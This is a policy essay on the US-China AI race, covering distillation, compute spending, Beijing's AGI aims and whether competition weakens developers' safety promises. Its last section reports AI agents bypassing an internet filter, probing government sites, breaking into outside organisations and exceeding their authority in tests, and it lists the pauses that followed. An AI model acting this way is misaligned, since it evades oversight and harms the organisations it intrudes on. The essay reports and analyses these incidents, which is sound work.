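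Beijing rejected the claims. It said many AI companies use distillation, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations" and accused it of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Distillation is common, but that doesn't address the accusation of unauthorised access. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute called the allegations contested but thought they mattered strategically, because the United States had concentrated on controlling chips and was now discovering that a model's answers can also transfer technology.

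The agencies want American companies to make copying their models less rewarding. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists proposed measures, including varying the answers, limiting how much reasoning the model shows, and moving suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. A legitimate heavy user mistaken for a copier would then get worse answers without knowing why.

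Distillation shortens leads for as long as the leader sells access to its models. It is less likely to put a follower ahead, because the follower is learning from a model someone else has already built. To overtake the leading American developers, a Chinese developer would also need to make advances of its own.

### Money, chips and access

A leader can try to stay ahead by outspending its rivals. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In late September Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round, which equals about six weeks of revenue at Anthropic's rate.

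Compute is similarly concentrated. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. More compute speeds up research, and it also lets a developer serve more customers and use the revenue to buy more compute. A lead could therefore grow even if nobody automated any research.

So far, having more money has done more to keep a small group of developers ahead than to keep any one of them in the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar revenues, so neither can easily outspend the other. Rich companies have also fallen behind poorer ones. When Moonshot launched K3 in July, Epoch scored it at 157.3, about three points above the best public models from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Richer companies then moved ahead of it. K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic,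 OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

A developer can also refuse to supply its rivals. SpaceXAI bought Cursor, a coding tool that ran on several developers' models, for $60 billion. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models and proposed 12 November as the date. A company that sells another developer's model can lose part of its product if a competitor of that developer buys the company.

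Cutting off access to the best models probably widens a lead, since it makes it harder for rivals to distill those models or build products on them. But the leader also gives up revenue that would have paid for compute. Customers who fear a cut-off have a reason to switch to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. If Washington and Beijing both restrict foreign access to their countries' best models, as each was considering in July, companies that never chose to cut anyone off would bear the cost.

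### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

Recursive self-improvement could make a lead last longer if it let the leader improve faster than its rivals could copy. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "led" less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, so the trend is only as reliable as Claude's assessment of its own work.

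Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling of the pace. This is less surprising if the 26 percent is a share of working time. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, projects would take 74 percent as long, and the pace would rise by about 35 percent. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The actual gain could be smaller, because Claude takes time, its work needs checking, and some experiments must wait for chips. It could also be larger, because Claude helps with work it doesn't lead.

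In the same month, Cunningham and co-authors estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet self-sustaining. Feedback is self-sustaining when each improvement leads to another at least as large, without extra people or chips. If a 10 percent improvement speeds up research enough to produce a further 6 percent, which produces another 3.6 percent, and so on, the total levels off at 25 percent. The total would keep growing if each improvement were at least as large as the last.

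Feedback that levels off can still help a leader. In that example, it raises a 10 percent gain to 25 percent. But rivals automate their research too, and developers who can't build their own tools can get similar ones from open-weight models. Automation at its present level therefore seems more likely to speed up all the developers than to move one further ahead. That would change if one developer kept a much better research model to itself. If its pace doubled and its rivals' did not, its lead would grow by about a month every month.

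### Leads that outsiders cannot see

Public rankings include only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic did not publicly release Claude Mythos 5, so nobody could evaluate it independently, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes. Rankings also measure a model together with its safeguards. In tests before Fable 5's launch, safeguards redirected roughly 8 percent of Artificial Analysis's tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

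An earlier version, Mythos Preview, had effects outside Anthropic before the public could use it. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that partner organisations were already using it to find and fix software flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that Mythos contributed, but other models could also have found some of the flaws.

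Even so, Mythos Preview may not have been far ahead. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, gives it a score of 159.2 on Anthropic's own capability index. On Epoch's index, the best public model in mid-April scored 158.6, and a model OpenAI released on 23 April scored 161.7. The two indexes may not share a scale, and this compares Anthropic's private model with OpenAI's public ones, though OpenAI may also have had a better model in-house.

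If a developer were escaping its rivals, they would take longer to match each new model than the one before, over several generations, and the gap in ability would also grow on tests that nobody had trained for. The delay should be measured from when the developer has a working model, because it may use the model privately for months before releasing it. A longer delay alone could mean that rivals had run short of chips. A steady delay could also hide an escape, because in the growth model a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the leader becomes many times more capable.

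The published numbers show nothing that clear. The open-weight gap has grown from three months and seven points to four months and eight points, but the change is small, and the gap compares open models with those of several closed developers at once. Checking for an escape would require knowing when each developer's internal models reached a given level and how much they were speeding up its research. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has promised to admit might be able to find this out if other developers admitted them too. Otherwise, the first sign might be an unexplained effect on the world, such as a sudden rise in the number of software flaws companies report.

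## Whether Beijing and Chinese developers are competing for AGI

The American case for racing assumes that China is trying to reach AGI first, but a country can stay a few months behind the frontier without wanting AGI at all. Several Chinese founders say they are trying to build AGI. Their ambitions don't show what the Chinese state wants, and the evidence about the state's aims is much more ambiguous.

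### What Beijing has planned

Most current policy comes from two documents, one of which is the AI+ Initiative, a strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government and daily life. The State Council, China's cabinet, launched it in August 2025. David Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official texts, lists its six domains in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* as science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. These cover areas from farming to elderly care. The State Council wants adoption of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, targets China could meet without improving its best model.

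The National People's Congress adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026. The plan runs to 2030 and promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*. One clause of the plan, at the end of a sentence about agents, robots and other technologies, calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", in the translation given in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. The clause gives no date and favours no technical approach.

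Readers disagree about how much that clause matters. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the Plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A participant in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, gave the mention less weight because it was half a sentence in 140 pages, and suspected that the planners didn't understand what AGI would mean. Another participant replied that a five-year plan sets top priorities, which usually affect who gets promoted. Even a short clause might therefore have some force, but an official can explore a pathway without building much.

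Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, believes the plans reflect Beijing's real goals. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. National programmes since 2017 have aimed at particular uses, such as manufacturing, health care and education. The government also chose "embodied AI" (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) as a key target of a new $138 billion venture capital fund. Embodied AI suits China because the country has strong supply chains for batteries, sensors and electric cars.

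Others have reached similar conclusions from the same plans. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in Caixin, found the Five-Year Plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many strong models. According to *生成式AI加速演进，新挑战怎么防* (马俊, 2026), Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in January that competition in AI was a marathon with a blurred finish line, and that the country that uses AI most efficiently will win, whoever makes the breakthroughs. The Plan's military section aims for "intelligentised" warfare, which Janes associates with autonomous systems and networked information, but an army can want these without believing in AGI.

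### A term with two translations

The Five-Year Plan uses the term 通用人工智能, in which 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose" and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence". A translator can write either "artificial general intelligence", which many English readers take to mean a machine that matches or surpasses people, or "general-purpose AI", which could describe an ordinary chatbot that does many tasks.

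The same six characters appear in China's 2017 AI plan, in a phrase about mathematical models and theory. If they mean AGI there, the 2026 Plan was not the first national plan to mention it, and if they mean general-purpose AI in both plans, neither mentions AGI.

Context sometimes clarifies what 通用人工智能 means. In spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for its development. ChinaTalk examined the dispute over the term in early 2025 through a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic pointed to a later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, which contrasted the term with specialised AI and described systems that can do several kinds of task, not systems that outthink people. The industry ministry then used the term in a funding round alongside the Metaverse and humanoid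 robots, for projects that planned data centres of just 1,024 chips.

But the term can also mean AGI in the American sense. In *中美通向AGI的不同道路比较* (2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University gives the English term alongside the Chinese one and describes a technology that could reshape the international balance of power. He also writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly put forward the concept. His essay appeared three months after the Five-Year Plan, so he either overlooked the plan's clause or didn't think it referred to AGI. Company heads often avoid the ambiguity by using the English abbreviation "AGI" in Chinese sentences.

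Lu contrasts the two countries less sharply than Chan does, and on his reading China could be working toward AGI without racing for it. He thinks American policy treats AGI as the end point of innovation and concentrates resources on ever stronger models. This could produce quick breakthroughs but depends heavily on a few companies and one technical approach. China, he says, treats general AI as infrastructure and expects progress to come from widespread use. This keeps more technical options open but takes more coordination, and breakthroughs may come slowly.

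### The case that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, thinks American analysts are wrong to conclude from China's many AI applications that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025), he argues that Beijing wants both frontier breakthroughs and widespread use. In his account, widespread use brings in money and political support, while breakthroughs give China technology that no foreign government can cut off.

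He traces this policy back to 2017. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore the "uncharted zones" of AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city promised to pool compute, fund research on large models, and explore new paths to 通用人工智能. Anhui and Inner Mongolia held competitions under the same name. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

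Johnson is right that a government can pursue both aims, and the institute in Beijing is hard to explain as a programme for better factory software. But he often has to infer AGI from texts that don't mention it. He says Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions", though Xi didn't use the term. None of the passages he quotes from the AI+ document use it either. He treats that document's milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 as confirmation that the Party's leaders have made AGI a goal, but the 2027 and 2030 targets are adoption rates. The provincial competitions were for "innovation applications", which fits general-purpose AI at least as well as AGI. He also cites the head of Alibaba as evidence of what the Party-state believes.

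Events since he wrote have supported his case somewhat. After Anthropic released Mythos, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint (2026). Officials were reacting to a specific advance at the frontier, which is better evidence than a phrase in a plan. However, Mythos worried them because it could find security flaws in software, an ability that a security ministry would want even if it had no interest in AGI.

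### Choice or shortage

If Beijing concentrates on applications only because it lacks chips, its aims could change once it has them, so its current focus is weak evidence of what it would do with more. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's focus on deployment largely to American export controls. Chan also counts limited access to compute and capital among the reasons.

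But Beijing has not concentrated the chips China already has. ChinaTalk's sceptic cited an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000. Instead, their owners had spread them across many smaller clusters and left a lot of them underused.

After Washington allowed exports of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, Beijing also limited imports of it to protect China's own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received conditional approval to buy some. Even so, a government that expected AGI within two or three years would probably have imported as many chips as it could, even if Huawei lost sales.

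China's leaders can mobilise the whole country when they think a technology matters enough. Chan describes the country's drive to build a self-sufficient chip industry as "Manhattan Project-like", and nothing comparable exists for AGI. Johnson could reasonably reply that chips come first because AGI needs them, but that implies a programme lasting many years rather than a sprint.

### What the founders say and what they can spend

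Chinese founders' statements are much less ambiguous. DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng has said, "Our destination is AGI." In June 2026 the company planned to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026).

In early 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's ultimate goal. He expected it to have more than 80 percent of human capabilities, and reasoned that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's output. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. His reasoning explains why a company would want to sell AGI, but not why it would need to stop others from having it.

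Zhipu has gone furthest towards recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 Tang Jie told employees that for the next two years the company would concentrate on AI systems that can improve themselves, an effort he named the "Touch High Project". Mint reports that he also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. Zhipu had just raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), so even $2 billion for that research would take half of it. Either Tang expects to raise far more money, or the promise is less firm than it sounds.

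Not every Chinese technology executive talks this way. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, has said that the most powerful AI at the time was far from AGI. 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded, has backed away from building foundation models, the large general models that developers use to build applications.

The founders who do want AGI have far less money than their American rivals.

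| Spender | What the figure covers | Approximate amount per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than $53 billion on AI over three years | $18 billion | Chan |
| Bank of China | $140 billion for the whole AI industry over five years | $28 billion | ChinaTalk |
| Microsoft | Capital spending on AI in 2025 | $80 billion | Chan |
| Stargate, an American data-centre project for OpenAI | Intended spending | $100 billion | ChinaTalk |
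| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Combined plans for 2026, as of April | $650 billion | Chan |

None of these figures measures spending on AGI. The Bank of China's money also goes to robotics and biomanufacturing, and American data centres serve ordinary customers. But at the rate in the table, Alibaba would need about four and a half years to spend what Microsoft spent in one. Smaller Chinese developers have even less. Zhipu and MiniMax raised $560 million and $620 million when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which is less than the four American companies plan to spend on average each day.

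### Price wars and borrowed designs

Chinese developers are also competing with one another to survive. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (David Lin, 2026) describes their competition as *neijuan*, or "involution", the Chinese word for rivalry that exhausts everybody and leaves nobody much better off. In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek made permanent a 75 percent price cut on V4-Pro, its best model.

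A company that cuts its prices by 75 percent has to sell four times as much to earn the same revenue. That is difficult when chips are scarce, as Moonshot found when it had to turn away new subscribers in July. A price cut can win customers and weaken rivals, but it leaves less money for research on AGI.

Open-weight models make it even harder for developers to keep prices up, because any company can host one and charge little more than it costs to run. By early 2025 Tencent's WeChat was offering DeepSeek's model, although Tencent trains its own. Developers also copy published designs, so a good idea from one Chinese laboratory quickly helps the others. Zhipu, for example, adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, a method that reduces the compute a model needs to process long texts.

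The companies also recruit each other's researchers, sometimes for millions of dollars. Local governments add to the competition: more than 30 provincial authorities support their own favoured AI companies, including some based in other provinces. In its development plan, Anhui justifies its investments by citing competition with other regions rather than national security. David Lin concludes that market forces drive China's progress in AI as much as the state does, and that Beijing often struggles to coordinate the result. Dividing money and chips among dozens of provincial favourites would be an odd strategy if Beijing wanted to reach AGI first, though fierce competition did help produce strong Chinese electric-car makers.

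Very little of this looks like a contest over who will control AGI. A founder who wanted sole control would keep his best model secret, but the leading Chinese developers have mostly published theirs. They have commercial reasons to publish. The investor Jenny Xiao, quoted in John Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, says they have no choice because Chinese consumers and businesses don't pay for software. An analyst told Liu that open models are also a kind of insurance, because other people could keep using them even if the United States sanctioned the company that made them.

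Chinese developers may be open only because they are behind, though, and one that took a clear lead might stop publishing. Chinese founders may also fear each other's control of AGI as much as Musk and Sutskever feared Hassabis's. No lawsuit in China has made their private emails public, so the lack of evidence for this fear doesn't mean much. But they would have less reason for it than American founders, because the Party can overrule any of them.

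### What holds the developers back

At the Beijing summit in January 2026, Justin Lin, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "below 20 percent", and he thought even 20 percent was very optimistic. He said American companies were putting massive compute into research on the next generation of models, while Chinese ones were "relatively stretched thin". Tang said at the same meeting that the gap "may be widening".

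Lin's estimate was an opinion rather than a calculation, and he gave it six months before Kimi K3 briefly topped the leaderboards. What it implies also depends on what people think is at stake. A Chinese company with a one in five chance of finishing first has good reason to look for profits elsewhere, but an American official who thinks the winner will dominate the world would find a one in five chance of losing alarmingly high.

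Chips are the main constraint. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had supplied at least 90 percent before 2023, but they can't make enough advanced ones. Export controls prevent Chinese factories from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so they have to use older machines that print each fine layer in several passes. Each extra pass adds cost and makes faulty chips more likely. Chan cites plans to increase advanced production fivefold within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has also built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, though commercial use is probably years away.

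AI chips also need fast memory to keep them supplied with data, and Qian names advanced memory and chips as the most important constraint. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but can't replace the chips it lacks. China's supposed advantage in data is also doubtful, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content and companies keep the text on platforms such as WeChat from competitors.

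Chinese laboratories pay less than American ones and have fewer staff. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. Tencent's Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks China has plenty of talented researchers but too few who take risks. He said Chinese companies were very good at reproducing an approach and sometimes improved it, but had yet to show that they could invent a new one.

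### How far ahead would be far enough

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Several told her that the United States should first get further ahead, through tighter export controls and measures against distillation. She concluded that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better". If so, no lead would be large enough for them to accept slowing down.

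Some of the numbers exist, and they show that the delay Amodei wants would use up the whole lead Anthropic hopes for. But neither has said how much of a lead should remain afterwards, so Qian's criticism is fair on that point.

It is reasonable not to choose a fixed number of months, because the same lead means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. At the 14 points a year that Epoch measured up to September 2026, a six-month lead equals seven points on its index. At the faster rate that the November scores imply, it equals 12. If five points still correspond to a doubling of task length, the leader could handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as its rival's in the first case and 5.3 times as long in the second. Someone who was comfortable with six months in 2025 might reasonably want a different number now, but they could still say what gap in capability they would accept, or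 which Chinese abilities would worry them.

Amodei's rule also doesn't require developers to wait for a larger lead before slowing down. With a lead of several months, they could slow down by one or two months immediately. The people Qian met in Washington were asking for something stricter than Amodei was.

President Trump's statements on 14 September are a better example of what she complains about. He wrote, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so," and warned the same day that slowing down could let China overtake the United States. Both statements could be true if the lead is small, but he didn't say how large a lead would make a short delay safe.

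Qian thinks the underlying problem is psychological. She argues that Americans who fear losing notice every Chinese strength but seldom ask whether it affects frontier models. She applies a useful test to claims about talent and electricity, asking whether the supposed advantage could let China overtake the United States during a slowdown. More power stations wouldn't, because China would still lack the chips to use the electricity.

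Her test works less well for the spread of AI through the economy. If the best American models stopped improving for a year, Chinese companies could spend that year putting models almost as good into factories, offices and weapons. The AI+ Initiative is meant to do much of that. Someone who expects power to come from using AI could accept every measurement of the American lead and still worry about a pause. But they would need to show that China deploys AI faster, and an ambitious adoption target doesn't prove that it does.

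### Beijing and the call for pacing

The Chinese government's first response to Amodei's September essay focused on containment. The *Global Times* said the essay's true agenda was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, said that "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports. Neither response shows what Beijing thinks of a slowdown alone, because Amodei had combined a slowdown with restrictions on chips for China. A country that was behind might welcome a slowdown by the leader if it came without the restrictions.

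Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned about hostile uses of AI in an article that came out a day after the essay, but it probably wasn't a reply. Chen didn't mention the American calls to slow down, and The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. He did accuse "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

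Chen's article supports both sides of the argument about China's aims. He called AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among the major powers and wanted to use China's ability to mobilise resources nationwide. In the same passage, he recommended self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach". Most of the dangers he described came from people using AI against China, through political rumours, espionage and cyberattacks. His remedies, listed in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), included a national platform for monitoring AI risks, new laws, and more research on chips and software, but not slowing AI development.

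Chinese officials have also described the danger that worries Amodei most. In 2025 the country's internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with people for control. The regulator's update, published two days after Amodei's essay, added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control. These statements suggest that some officials in Beijing take very powerful AI seriously, but not necessarily that they expect it soon. Some engineers at China's leading laboratories told *The Wall Street Journal* that an AI apocalypse seemed a distant concern and that they were more worried about catching up.

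### Evidence that would show a change of aim

ChinaTalk judged in early 2025 that its sceptic had the stronger case, but suggested that this could change if the government or large investors radically centralised resources and also changed how they spoke about AGI. Centralised compute would be the more convincing sign, because training a frontier model requires a very large number of chips working together, while officials and investors can change what they say without committing any resources. If Beijing took chips from provincial data centres and rival companies, put 100,000 or more of them in one place and reserved them for one or two developers, it would be hard to explain as a policy for using AI in hospitals and factories. State compute for Zhipu's work on self-improving AI would be weaker evidence of the same change.

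Beijing might also start importing as many foreign chips as it can get, even at Huawei's expense. Planners could replace targets for adoption rates with one for what the best model must be able to do. A *People's Daily* article that defined 通用人工智能 as AI that matches or surpasses people would also remove some of the ambiguity.

A ban on publishing the strongest models would be harder to interpret. Chinese authorities were already discussing limits on foreign access in July, and they could want such limits to prevent misuse or to retaliate against American restrictions. A ban would be stronger evidence of a push for AGI if developers also had to keep their methods from one another and hand them to a single state laboratory. More chip factories would be weak evidence, since China wants those anyway. Officials could hide the purpose of a large new computing cluster, but the companies that lost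 chips to it would notice.

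## Whether competition makes developers cut safety

People who warn about racing believe that rivalry makes developers less careful. If they are right, developers will weaken their safety promises when competitors get close, few will stop work alone, and those that do will lose ground. Developers have weakened their promises roughly as expected, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped work without waiting for anyone else.

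### Promises with exceptions for competitors

OpenAI worried in its 2018 charter that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, and the founders of competing AI companies have rarely thought well of one another's values.

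Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sorted the company's own models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they were. A level 2 model couldn't reliably give anyone more help with building a biological weapon than a web search would, while a level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge build one. Each level required certain safeguards, and Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't put them in place.

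A later version of Anthropic's safety policy added an exception for cases where another developer was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own model would then add little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the American government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety rules in April 2025, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment.

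These exceptions make some sense for misuse. If people can already learn how to make a weapon from a rival's model, withholding a second model that gives the same instructions protects few people. But the exceptions make less sense for loss of control, because each unsafe model adds another chance of disaster. If two models each had an independent 10 percent chance of escaping control, releasing both would create a 19 percent chance that at least one escaped.

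In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor and Transformer. This is close to the racing model, where the leader is careful only when it is well ahead. The change is good evidence that competition weakened a written promise, though it doesn't show that Anthropic removed any particular safeguard.

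### Coxon's resignation and the employees' letter

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He said neither company was acting responsibly and accused the industry of "gambling with our ...". In his account, as summarised by Sharma and Monalisa in *The Indian Express*, a company may see that it is moving too fast and still conclude that it can't slow down, because a competitor won't. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, so resigning probably cost him money. He knew how the companies trained models but may have known less about why executives chose their schedules.

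Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) quotes Hubinger putting the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. His reply supports Coxon's view of the danger, but not necessarily Coxon's claim that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each discussed slowing down at about the same time, whether or not Coxon prompted them. Altman had raised with his staff the idea of a joint slowdown. In his September essay, Amodei accepted that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but said that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit".

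Employees had already called for preparations in case the industry needed to slow down, though not for an immediate halt, in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The discussion became more urgent after the attack on Hugging Face, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. OpenAI discovered only after the attack that its models had had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training.

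### What the developers stopped in 2026

The table is based on the companies' announcements and press reports, including KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding what it does.

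| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | For how long | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Mythos | About four months | Concern about its hacking ability |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Ended 28 August | The same attack |
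| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Its models had broken into three organisations |
| Announced by 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it trusted new safeguards | An agent had got past an internet filter |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | It exceeded its authority in internal tests |
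| 9 October | Anthropic | Live internet access in all internal evaluations | Until it had confirmed its monitoring worked | More cases of models reaching outside systems |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's September pause had the widest scope. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Press Trust of India reported this incident as the trigger, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

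These companies had delayed models before, though usually for less time. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei ordered more tests, even though rivals were about to release models and he was closing a funding round valuing the company at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week, the team decided the model was less dangerous than it had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, says Amodei called the delay painful. The episode shows that he would accept a short delay under pressure, but not whether he would have accepted a long one.

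### The announcements of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems, according to a Reuters report carried by Global News. Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

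Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. However, Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its stock market debut. The company kept selling new models while it delayed one that would earn money later.

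Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which its researchers may not use that model to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, since it would give people time to study each model before using it to build the next.

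Researchers can keep using the previous model during the 14-day wait, so the amount of work they lose depends on how much the new model would speed them up. If it would make them 20 percent faster, they would lose the equivalent of 2.8 days of work at the old speed, or 12 to 18 days if the wait lasted 60 to 90 days. If it would double their speed, they would lose a full 14 days during a 14-day wait. The rule would therefore slow a developer most when AI was speeding up its research most, which is when Amodei thinks a limit matters.

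The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also defended commercial competition, saying it drives progress and helps prevent concentrated power. They said the September pause had been a real competitive disadvantage. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI asked every frontier developer to promise that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The company named no capability threshold, date or body to enforce the promise.

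Some researchers think delays of this size are far too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations. On his view, Anthropic's delay is evidence that a company can slow down a little, but competition still keeps it from slowing down enough.

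### Why they stopped

Most of these pauses followed incidents and covered the activity that had gone wrong. OpenAI paused tool use after agents escaped their restrictions, and Anthropic removed its models' internet access after they reached outside systems during tests. A company worried about safety would do this, but so would one worried about lawsuits or its reputation. Incidents don't always lead to a pause. KTVU's list includes Google's disclosure on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google disclosed this only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, and then released four frontier models in about a month.

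Liability might explain the pauses that followed break-ins, because the victims could sue. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about lawsuits over harm from its models (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also said that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Fear of lawsuits should therefore make a developer more careful about ordinary hacking incidents than about disasters that would bankrupt it anyway. Liability is a weak explanation for the six-week training delay, which Anthropic says was not caused by any incident.

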